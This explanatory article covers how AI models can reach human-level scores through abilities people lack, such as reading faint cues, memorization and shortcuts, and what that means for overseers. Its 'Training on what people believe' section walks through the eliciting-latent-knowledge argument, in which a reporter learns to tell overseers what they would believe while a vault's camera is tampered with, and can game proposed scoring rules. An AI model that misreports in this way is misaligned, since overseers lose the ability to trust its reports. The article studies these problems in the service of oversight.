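# Superhuman component abilities within human-level AI performance, and their consequences for oversight

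## How a human-level score can contain abilities people lack

An artificial intelligence (AI) model can match people's scores on a task while relying on abilities that people do not have. People and models both combine several component abilities (also called subskills) to do a task, such as perceiving the material, recalling knowledge and drawing inferences. A model may be much weaker than people at one of these and much stronger at another, and the differences can cancel out in the total score. A component ability is superhuman if the model exceeds people at it, whatever the model's score on the whole task. Such abilities complicate the job of an overseer, a person or AI system that judges a model's work and decides whether to trust, correct or reward it. The overseer usually sees the score and has to infer what produced it, and can be badly wrong in making the natural assumption that the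 model did what a person would have done.

### Clever Hans

Von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, had taught his horse Hans for four years with wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot. He appeared to add, handle fractions, spell names and know the calendar. He did this even for strangers when von Osten was absent, which made a simple fraud unlikely. A commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched him that September and found no trick.

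*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes experiments showing that the horse got his answers from the people present. Pfungst first varied what the questioner knew. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner could see it, but in only 8% of 49 tests when nobody present could. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the total.

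Pfungst then tested whether Hans needed to see the questioner. With large blinders fitted, Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he certainly could not. An earlier pair had been so small that he could see round them in an unknown number of trials. Observers who counted those trials as blind had concluded that he did not need to see anyone. Hans also answered reliably when the questioner was up to three and a half metres away, but failed altogether beyond four and a half.

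Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. Hans began to tap when a questioner leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and stopped when the questioner's head jerked slightly upward at the expected count. Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. He would ask for 13, stay bent until the count reached 20, and get 20 taps. This is stronger evidence than the blinders because it shows that the movement alone could produce a wrong answer chosen in advance.

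In the laboratory, Pfungst played the horse's part, tapping while 25 people each thought of a number. All but two unknowingly made the same kind of head movement, which seldom reached a millimetre. Pfungst concluded that Hans perceived movement far better than the average person. With practice, however, Pfungst learned to read the same signs well enough to guess numbers as high as 96. Most people did not learn this so easily, and spectators who knew what to look for still said they had seen nothing.

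Hans's admirers credited him with arithmetic he could not do. Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who directed the investigation, underestimated the horse's eyesight. He admitted in his introduction to the book that he could not believe a horse would see movements that a circus manager missed, and that he had expected to find some kind of faint whisper.

### One score, two ways of reaching it

The head jerk was a cue, meaning a feature of the input that helps predict the right answer, whether or not people can see it and whether or not it is relevant to the question. Hans's success also shows the difference between performance, which is the observed score, and competence, which is the general ability that the test's designers want to measure. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as a system's capacity to meet the standard of success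 under ideal conditions, and points out that good performance and competence can each occur without the other. For example, a student can do well by cheating without knowing the material, or know the material but panic and do badly.

Human-level performance means only that a model's score on a whole task is close to that of a stated group of people under stated conditions. The framework *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends comparing models with a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model.

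Suppose a test has 100 items and people score 75 on it by understanding the subject. A model does not understand the subject, but 80 of the items contain a cue that people cannot see, and the model uses it to answer 90% of those items correctly. It gets 15% of the other 20 items right, about what it would get by guessing among six or seven options. Assume that people find both kinds of item equally hard.

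| | Items | People, correct | Model, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items with the cue | 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Items without the cue | 20 | 15 | 3 |
| Whole test | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Same test, cue removed | 100 | 75 | 15 |

The totals are identical, but 17 of the model's 25 mistakes fall on the 20 items where it had no cue to read. An evaluator also can't tell from the total of 75 how much the model depends on the cue. A second model that read a cue perfectly on 60 items and got 15 of the remaining 40 right would also score 75, but would fall to about 38 without the cue. To tell these models apart, the evaluator has to remove the cue or break the score down by item, and both require suspecting that a cue exists.

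### Three kinds of surplus ability

Three kinds of ability can fill the gap. One is detecting faint cues, as Hans did. For example, models can tell a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists cannot do by eye. Researchers often report how well a model detects such a cue as an AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high AUC shows that the model can detect the cue, but doesn't show whether it uses the cue in other tasks.

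Another family of abilities is memorization. A large language model (LLM) can reproduce specific content from its training data instead of working out an answer, and it can do so over far more text than anyone could read. The third family is handling more text at once than a person can keep in mind. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) identifies both advantages in LLMs, which have better long-term memory of training examples and better short-term memory of earlier words in a passage than people do. These advantages help make LLMs much more accurate than people at predicting the next word, and therefore worse as scientific models of how people read. The paper calls for models with memories more like ours.

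These abilities are not defects in themselves, but a method built on one may fail when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In one of its examples, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to help predict the diagnosis. A person could have seen the token but would have had little reason to use it.

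A model can use an unfamiliar method without taking a shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf compare two imaginary models that do addition. One looks up sums in an enormous stored table and can't answer any sum outside it. The other has learned a general procedure that differs from the one people use. Only the first lacks competence, and Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for marking down the second because it is unlike us. The table below applies this distinction to each of the three families. Its entries are illustrations, except for the hospital token.

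| Ability | Fails when conditions change: a shortcut | Keeps working: unfamiliar but reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint cues | Recognising the hospital in order to predict pneumonia | Picking up a real sign of disease too faint for a radiologist |
| Remembering | Looking up sums in a stored table | Recalling the fact that the question asks for |
| Handling long texts | Choosing whichever passage repeats the question's wording | Comparing every clause of a long contract with every other |

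The same ability can be reliable for one task and unreliable for another. Hans's eye for movement made him excellent at reading people's head movements, but it was a hopeless way to do arithmetic. Telling reliable methods from unreliable ones also requires the right test. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons in images where the position of the shape happened to match its category. Shape, size and position would all have given the right answers on new images of the same kind. The network relied on position, which became clear only when it was tested on images that broke the pattern and its accuracy dropped to guessing. A method that still works after one such change may fail after another, so "reliable" always means reliable across the changes someone has tested.

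The two columns call for different responses. With a shortcut, the overseer needs to remove the cue, retrain the model or stop relying on the model. A reliable but alien method may be the reason for using a machine; Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine people may want something better than the human rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) allows for something similar in scientific discovery, but argues that models need to grasp human abstractions to explain themselves to people. The overseer still has to check an alien method, and a person cannot simply redo the work the same way.

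### The overseer's two errors

An overseer who interprets the model's 75 as they would a person's can go wrong in two ways. The first is to overestimate what the model can do elsewhere. A person's good exam result is evidence that they know much that was not on the exam, because people who can answer those questions usually share a way of understanding the subject. Some exams deliberately rely on this by including what researchers call a keystone set, a small group of questions that only someone who understood the concept would answer correctly throughout. A good score is not evidence of such understanding in the cue-reading model, and anyone who uses its score to predict its performance in a setting without the cue will overestimate it by 60 points.

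The other error is to underestimate what else the model can do. Its score looks like an average candidate's, so the overseer has no reason to suspect that it can read a cue people can't see. That ability might well be useful, or dangerous, on a different task. If the cue appeared in every item of the next test, the model would score 90 and beat people by 15 points.

People can also underestimate a model when it fails for some reason other than lacking the ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, which people had handled better than language models. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples to make the comparison fairer, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had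 faced.

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe a closely related pair of mistakes in the study of machine cognition. Researchers may read human-like tendencies into a model's output too easily, or dismiss a capacity because the model does not achieve it in a recognisably human way. Researchers who guard against only one mistake tend to make the other. A reader who learns from Hans to distrust every impressive result will eventually repeat Stumpf's mistake about the horse's eyesight.

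### "Strange intelligence"

Uneven abilities also make "human-level" a poor summary of a whole system. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning that it combines superhuman capacities with failures few people would show, sometimes within a single domain. "Strange" in this sense means unlike us and does not rank a system above or below us. An intelligence can also be familiar in its behavior but unfamiliar in its internal workings, as the 75-point model is for as long as the test stays the same.

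Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main objection to "human-level" is that it depends on how tasks are weighted. To place a system on one scale, someone has to list the kinds of task, decide how much each counts and combine the results, and another equally plausible set of weights would give a very different answer. The standard also changes, as when chess stopped counting as a pinnacle of intellect once machines could play it. They conclude that neither a bizarre failure nor a brilliant result on one type of task justifies a verdict on the whole system.

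Recent measurements show this unevenness. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested people and models on 85 visual problems, such as counting the connected pieces in an image. Three people averaged 96.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a strong model at reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. Models that score well can also make different errors from people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested 45 vision models on how they group visual elements, and 34 were more accurate than the human observers. Only four of those 34 made errors on the same trials as people about as consistently as two people do with each other.

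Models can differ from people for reasons other than superior ability. *CogGym* (2026) compared models with people across 258 psychology experiments and found that, even within one topic, the same model could match human answers almost perfectly in some experiments and barely better than chance in others. In the 11 experiments with published accuracy figures, people averaged 0.79 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.73, a difference too small to be statistically significant in so few experiments. Gemini resembled people more in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. If superhuman skill had caused the mismatch, Gemini should have resembled people less in those experiments.

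The argument about weights is strongest against "human-level" as a label for a whole system. The term still has a definite meaning for a single task with a stated group of people and stated conditions, provided the conditions include the mix of items. In the example, if *c* is the share of items that contain the cue, the model scores 15 + 75*c* out of 100, while people score 75 whatever the mix. The model reaches human level when *c* is 0.8 and would score 52.5 if half the items contained the cue.

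## What a score on a human test can and cannot prove

When a student passes a game theory exam, the examiner concludes that the student could also apply the theory to cases the exam didn't cover. Whether that conclusion holds for a model depends on how models can misunderstand things.

### The keystone argument

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) works out what must be true for the examiner's inference to hold. It starts with all the strings of text relevant to a concept. For a haiku, these include possible definitions and poems that may or may not qualify. An interpretation is a function *f* that gives each string a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is *g*. Of all conceivable interpretations, people hold only a small set, *H*. Every member of *H* other than *g* is a way for a person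 to misunderstand the concept.

A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of strings that rules out every human misunderstanding, meaning that if *f* belongs to *H* and *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *g*. Suppose people misunderstand haikus in just two ways. Some think the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, the example Mancoridis and colleagues use. Others think any three short lines make a haiku.

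| String | Correct | Person who believes 5-8-5 | Person who accepts any three short lines | A model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The definition "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A 5-7-5 poem | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A 5-8-5 poem | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A 3-5-3 poem | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both kinds of confused person reject the correct definition, so the definition alone is a keystone. A person who accepts it must have the right interpretation. The model also accepts it but then classifies a 5-8-5 poem as a haiku, a combination that no person in the example would produce. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of legend.

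Four strings allow 2⁴ = 16 interpretations. Eight of them accept the definition, and seven of those eight are wrong. One question is enough for people only because *H* contains three interpretations instead of 16. If a model could hold any of the 16, an examiner would have to ask about all four strings, and a real concept has far too many strings for that.

Formally, a keystone test is valid for models if no interpretation open to them falls outside *H*. The cue-reading model of the previous section violates this condition because it answers according to a cue that people cannot see.

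The argument relies on an idealized view of people. A single correct definition is weak evidence of understanding even in people, since many students can recite a definition they cannot apply. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* also points out that exams favor people who are good at exams.

### Models that define a concept and then misapply it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first had to define each concept. It then had to classify examples as true or false instances, generate an instance that met set constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, behavioral scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

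The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, their failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The researchers doubled the classification error rate so that 1 would stand for guessing, since a model that guesses between "true" and "false" is wrong half the time. The models actually misclassified about 28 examples in every 100 and failed 40 in every 100 of the other tasks, so classification was the easiest of the three despite its higher reported rate.

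Some of the failures are hard to dismiss. GPT-4o correctly described an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then acknowledged, when asked, that the word did not rhyme. The overall rates are harder to interpret because the researchers did not give people the same tasks. They give examples of failures that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. But informed people could well disagree about whether a Reddit post shows a particular bias, and without human scores it's impossible to say how much of the 28% is specific to models.

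The researchers also tried a bigger keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, but it helped only modestly. However, their standard was strict. A concept counted as understood only if the model then got ten further classification questions right, and a model with 95% accuracy would get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. Another way to enlarge a keystone is to test one concept through many variations, as the puzzle collection ConceptARC does.

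A model might fail because it has a consistent but odd interpretation, or because it has no stable interpretation at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether its output was an example. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. A model that contradicts itself doesn't have a single function *f*, so its problem is worse than the framework assumes. But when o3-mini graded its own answers to exam-style questions, it was wrong about a third of the time.

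All these models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind current ones. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended the self-contradiction test to 491 concepts and ten mostly newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It was a follow-up rather than a replication, because it did not retest whether models that can define a concept can also use it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with themselves was 0.89 after they had produced a valid example and 0.67 after an invalid one. The 2025 result converts to 0.78 for valid and invalid examples combined. The two studies used different concepts, so these scores don't measure a trend, but the problem clearly persisted.

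Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that more consistent models reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed clinical mistakes, even after allowing for benchmark scores. Ten models and one clinical dataset are limited evidence, but the result is what one would expect under the keystone framework, because a model can apply a wrong interpretation very consistently.

Test scores are still useful. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another random sample from the same source. Problems arise when people use the score to predict performance on a different task, which they do routinely. Researchers use the term "human generalization function" for the way people infer from a model's answer to one question how it will do on others.

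### When people and models both score near 100%

The keystone problem leads people to overestimate a model, but a test that is too easy can hide how good a model is. Suppose one model gets one question in 1,000 wrong and another gets one in 100,000 wrong. On a 100-question exam, the first has about a 90% chance of a perfect score and the second a 99.9% chance. If both get perfect scores, the examiner learns almost nothing about the hundredfold difference in their error rates, or about how far either model is ahead of a person who also got everything right.

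Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses chess to show how to avoid this ceiling. In 1970, grandmasters could have judged a chess program by grading its moves. By the late 1990s this would have failed, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. Chess engines instead play each other, and the results reveal differences that no human grader could see. Manheim notes that, by this measure, engines became vastly better than the best human players about a decade after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

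Most work has no equivalent of winning a game. In mathematics, a proof can show that a model has solved a problem no person could. But in medicine the answer key usually comes from doctors, and Manheim asks what happens when a model finds a cancer on a scan that no human can see. If radiologists label 50 of 1,000 scans as cancer and miss another 10 because the cancers are too faint, a model that finds all 60 scores 990 against their labels, while a model that agrees with the radiologists scores 1,000. The better model looks worse until someone follows up the ten patients, and Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. Better treatment advice would be even harder to recognize, because doctors would reject the model's unfamiliar recommendations and never see how they would have turned out.

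### Training on what people believe

If developers train a model on such an answer key, they reward it for agreeing with the radiologists. Christiano, Cotra and Xu developed this problem into a general argument about oversight in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond by running a vault whose machinery is too complicated for its owner to operate. The system's predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they like.

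Some of those actions might let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake, or interfere with the camera. The video would look fine, but to predict it correctly, the predictor would have to account for the tampering in its calculations. It has latent knowledge, the argument's term for information that affects its predictions but does not appear in them.

The natural remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" using the predictor's internal state. People cannot provide reliable answers for cases they don't understand. So they train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure what happened, and hope that it will go on answering truthfully in harder ones. Two quite different reporters could result:

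- A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If that state implies that the diamond is gone, it answers "no".
- A human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that answer.

If the predictor has worked out what happened, the direct translator gives the true answer and the human simulator gives the answer a person would give. When people label every training case correctly, the two reporters give the same answers in training and get identical marks. They differ only where people are fooled, which is where the owner needs help. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 training cases, the human simulator scores higher, because the direct translator loses 50 marks for being right and the simulator loses none.

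Christiano and colleagues then looked for training data that would separate the two, and found a counterexample to each proposal. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person, and then labels what really happened. This data would catch a reporter that imitates the person who was fooled, but not one that reasons as well as anyone could using human concepts, because that reporter could work out a trick devised by a human.

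Another proposal was to have AI assistants teach people more about the world so that people could label harder cases. But the predictor was trained by gradient descent, the automatic adjustment process used to train neural networks, and may have learned things that people would need far more computation to discover and explain. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a shorter restatement of the problem, describes this as a gap between what gradient descent and human science can learn with similar resources.

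Christiano and colleagues also considered having people adopt whichever model of the world makes the best predictions. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", which they call an ontology mismatch. People using it could then no longer label whether the diamond was there.

Changing the scoring has run into similar trouble. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are more sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a person would find plausible.

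This is a worst-case argument, in which one conceivable failure is enough to reject a method. It shows that correct answers on human-labelled cases do not guarantee honest answers elsewhere, but not that real training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. A lot depends on how hard it is to translate the predictor's concepts into ours. If "the diamond is in the room" matches something simple inside the predictor, a direct translator may be easy to learn, but if the predictor's concepts are very unlike ours, imitating a person could be simpler.

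### Will capable models share human concepts?

Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, expected models to become easier to understand and then harder as they improved. Evan Hubinger described this view in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, but warned that the post was Hubinger's own interpretation. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones rely on muddled concepts because they lack the capacity for better ones, and their concepts get clearer as models improve further. Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than its weaker predecessor AlexNet. Olah guessed that this trend would end around human level, and that concepts would then remain crisp but become "quite alien". Hubinger thought this decline in interpretability might reflect the limits of a human overseer, and that an overseer with AI assistance might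 keep up.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better at finding the best one, and deep networks tend toward simple solutions. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. When language models were better at predicting text, their representations matched those of vision models more closely.

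Huh and colleagues take a set of images with captions and find, for each item, its ten nearest neighbors according to the vision model and its ten nearest according to the language model. The score is the average share of neighbors that appear in both lists. The best match scored 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two neighbors in ten, and they do not settle whether that is a high score. They also acknowledge that special-purpose systems may not converge, and that developers who deliberately imitate human reasoning may be causing some of the convergence.

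Later tests have narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise automatically as networks get wider or deeper. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of images and captions and counting only the similarity that exceeded the shuffled level. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between language ability and one common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. As models improve, their representations become more alike in which items are close to each other, but not in how close those items are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that these measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast isn't simply between local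 and global structure.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the ten neighbors but searched for them in much larger collections. Agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above chance, which is below one in a million. In a collection of 1,024, the nearest neighbor of a photo of a car may be any other vehicle. Among millions, the vision model's nearest neighbor is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that agreement improves with stronger language models but levels off for recent ones.

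*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the collapse comes at least partly from holding the number of neighbors fixed, since an item's ten nearest neighbors are much closer to it in a collection of millions than in a small one. Koepke and colleagues had themselves found that agreement holds steady when the neighborhood is always 1% of the collection. The two sides agree on much of the arithmetic but differ over how much fine detail two models must share to count as having the same representation.

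Joining models together gives more direct evidence that they share structure. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) used a simple mapping to connect the internals of pairs of models that predict how an environment will change. Several pairs could still plan well when connected, although differences in architecture limited this. But even a close match may not mean that two models represent the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't settle what a representation is about. If an internal state rises both with pneumonia and with the metal token on one hospital's X-rays, it could stand for either, and a matching state in a second model would be just as ambiguous.

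Agreement among models also differs from agreement with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that if brains shared the common representation, the hypothesis would predict a better match to brain recordings from larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models that handle images as well as text. Researchers can test those predictions on models at or below human level. Olah's guess is about what happens above that level, so comparisons among models that have not passed it cannot refute his guess.

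Broad agreement between models may not be enough for the vault's owner. A vision model and a language model could both represent diamonds as similar to jewelry, yet distinguish a diamond from a good fake in different ways. If Koepke and colleagues are right, models currently diverge on this kind of detail, at least between images and text.

### Are superhuman abilities attached or integrated?

A separate dispute is about how closely a superhuman ability is tied to the rest of a model. Suppose a model writes extremely fast code for graphics chips. The skill may be narrow and largely separate from the model's other abilities. Developers could then, in principle, move it into a small separate program with little loss, and it would not help the model with other work. Or the skill may be built from general reasoning and strategies that the model could apply to a very different problem after a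 little practice. In that case, a small program could not match it without becoming broadly capable itself.

An overseer can test and restrict an attached ability by itself, but finding one reveals little about what else the model can do. If the ability is integrated, a superhuman result in one domain is a reason to suspect superhuman ability in others, including ones that nobody has tested.

One view is that today's models are mostly at the attached end, especially for heavily trained skills, and will move towards integration as they improve. Powerful models might still integrate their skills less well than people do, but make up for it with speed, memory and knowledge. Skeptics reply that there is little evidence for such a shift. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so a model that does well on a supposedly unfamiliar task may have practised it. It is also unclear how much people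 transfer skills between subjects, since someone who excels at one and quickly learns another may simply learn everything fast.

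## Experiments that remove or plant cues

An overseer who suspects that a model relies on some cue can remove what a person would need to answer the question and see whether the model still succeeds, which researchers call a partial-input test. The overseer can also plant a cue that points to a particular answer, preferably a wrong one, and see whether the model follows it. Pfungst did both with Hans, first with the blinders and then by staying bent until the horse had tapped 20 instead of 13.

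Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall color, although rats hardly see color. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability vanished once the experimenters controlled for smell. Geirhos and colleagues classify the rules a model might learn by the range of data on which each rule works. The table applies their taxonomy to the network that had to distinguish stars from moons.

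| Kind of rule | Example | Training images | New images of the same kind | Images that break the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitted | Look up each training image | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Go by position | Works | Works | Fails |
| Intended | Go by shape | Works | Works | Works |

Removing or planting a cue can distinguish the last two rows, which most benchmarks can't do because they take their test questions from the same source as the training data.

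### Judging a sentence without its premise

In natural language inference, a model is given a premise and classifies a second sentence, the hypothesis, as definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a standard dataset for this task. Each worker saw a premise and was asked to write one hypothesis of each kind. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, workers wrote that at least three people were on the dock (definitely true), that she was selling the sticks to help provide for her family (possibly true), and that she was not taking money for them (definitely false).

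Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier using only the words and word pairs in each hypothesis, without the premise. It still got 67.0% right on SNLI, where always giving the most common answer would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it scored 52% to 54%, against a baseline of about 35%.

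The classifier had picked up the workers' habits. The workers often wrote false hypotheses by adding a negation, true ones by using vaguer words such as "animal" or "outdoors", and possible ones by inventing a purpose. The example in their instructions contained both "animals" and "outdoors". A person can easily see any of these cues but lacks a tally of how often each word goes with each answer across the whole dataset.

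Gururangan and colleagues then tested three strong models that did see the premises. The best scored 93.4% on the questions that the premise-free classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. Discarding the easy questions would not have solved the problem, because deleting every false hypothesis containing "no", for example, would make the word a sign that a hypothesis is not false.

Newer data has the same weakness. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers that don't see the premise also succeed on hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on human ones, so the models may write in similar ways.

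### Invisible features that work on ordinary photographs

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations change real information that people cannot see, whereas many researchers had treated the errors as glitches.

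They define a feature as a function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero, meaning that it correlates with the correct label. It is robust if this average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to each image. A useful but non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but a small change can make it indicate the wrong class.

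To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues planted them:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on ordinary images.
2. They took each training image, such as a dog, chose a target class, such as "cat", and adjusted the pixels very slightly until the classifier answered "cat". People still saw a dog.
3. They labelled the altered image "cat".
4. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

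The new training set looks entirely mislabelled to a person, but the classifiers still learned from it. The table shows their accuracy on normal test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and from a simplified version of the larger ImageNet collection.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
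| Altered images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row has the lowest scores but is the best evidence. When the targets are random, an image's visible content is almost no help in predicting its label, but the alterations can leak a little useful visible information. Gabriel Goh found that this leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy. With fixed targets, every dog might be labelled "cat" and every cat "bird". A classifier that learned from the visible shapes would then call every normal dog a cat and get nothing right. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the invisible patterns. The test photographs were unaltered, so the same patterns must occur naturally in pictures of real cats.

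Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to keep mainly the features used by a classifier that resists small alterations. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier that was accurate on normal photographs and much harder to fool with such alterations.

The result has held up well. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several groups published comments and rebuttals in the journal *Distill*, and even the initial skeptics replicated and extended it. It does not explain every adversarial example, since Preetum Nakkiran built some that carry no such information. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the interpretation rather than the result, and proposes that a feature's true usefulness depends on whether it helps under several learning methods.

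These features work on new photographs, so they are not plain shortcuts, but they are not fully reliable either, because anyone who can alter the pixels can reverse them. A classifier that uses them might be fine for sorting holiday pictures but a poor choice for security.

### Answering from the options alone

Multiple-choice tests allow a similar experiment, in which the model sees the answer options but not the question. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tried this in *BenchMarker* on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. A majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right on 49% of the questions.

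Some of this success comes from reasonable inference. In one example the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could notice that the first three are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is probably about recycling, and answer that question correctly, as a well-prepared student might. It could also take a shortcut and pick the soda can because it is the only drink.

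To separate the two, Balepur and colleagues also asked the models to guess the missing question. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models chose the right option and guessed a question that did not match the real one. By this standard, only about 12% of the items had shortcuts. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the figure fell from 83% to 6%. GPT-5 judged whether the questions matched and agreed with human judgments 82% of the time.

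A model that guesses blindly will sometimes be right, so the 12% includes some luck. The method may also overstate inference, because a model could reconstruct a question from memory. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online, so at least some of the apparent inference on that test could be memory.

The questions flagged as having shortcuts did not inflate the models' scores. Ten models that saw the full questions averaged about 77% both on these questions and on the rest, and removing the flagged questions did not change the models' ranking.

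A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, is another clue to its method. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) planted cues such as duplicate options and found that the written reasoning revealed them. The study treats this reasoning as soft evidence because it is difficult to prove that a model's explanation matches what it did. Giving GPT-5 Mini more time to reason only slightly raised its score when it saw the answer options without the question.

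### A fake-news detector that learned house style

The ISOT corpus is a popular dataset for training fake-news detectors. Its real articles all come from the news agency Reuters, and its fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Detectors routinely score above 0.98 on it, where 1 is perfect. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) shows that a detector can score this high without assessing whether anything is true.

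Verma first removed the articles' text and kept only their subject labels. A classifier scored a perfect 1.000 because the real and fake articles share no subject labels. Verma then kept the text but removed the subject labels, the agency's name and duplicate articles, which lowered the score only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. When Verma also deleted the 1,000 most predictive words, the score was still 0.926.

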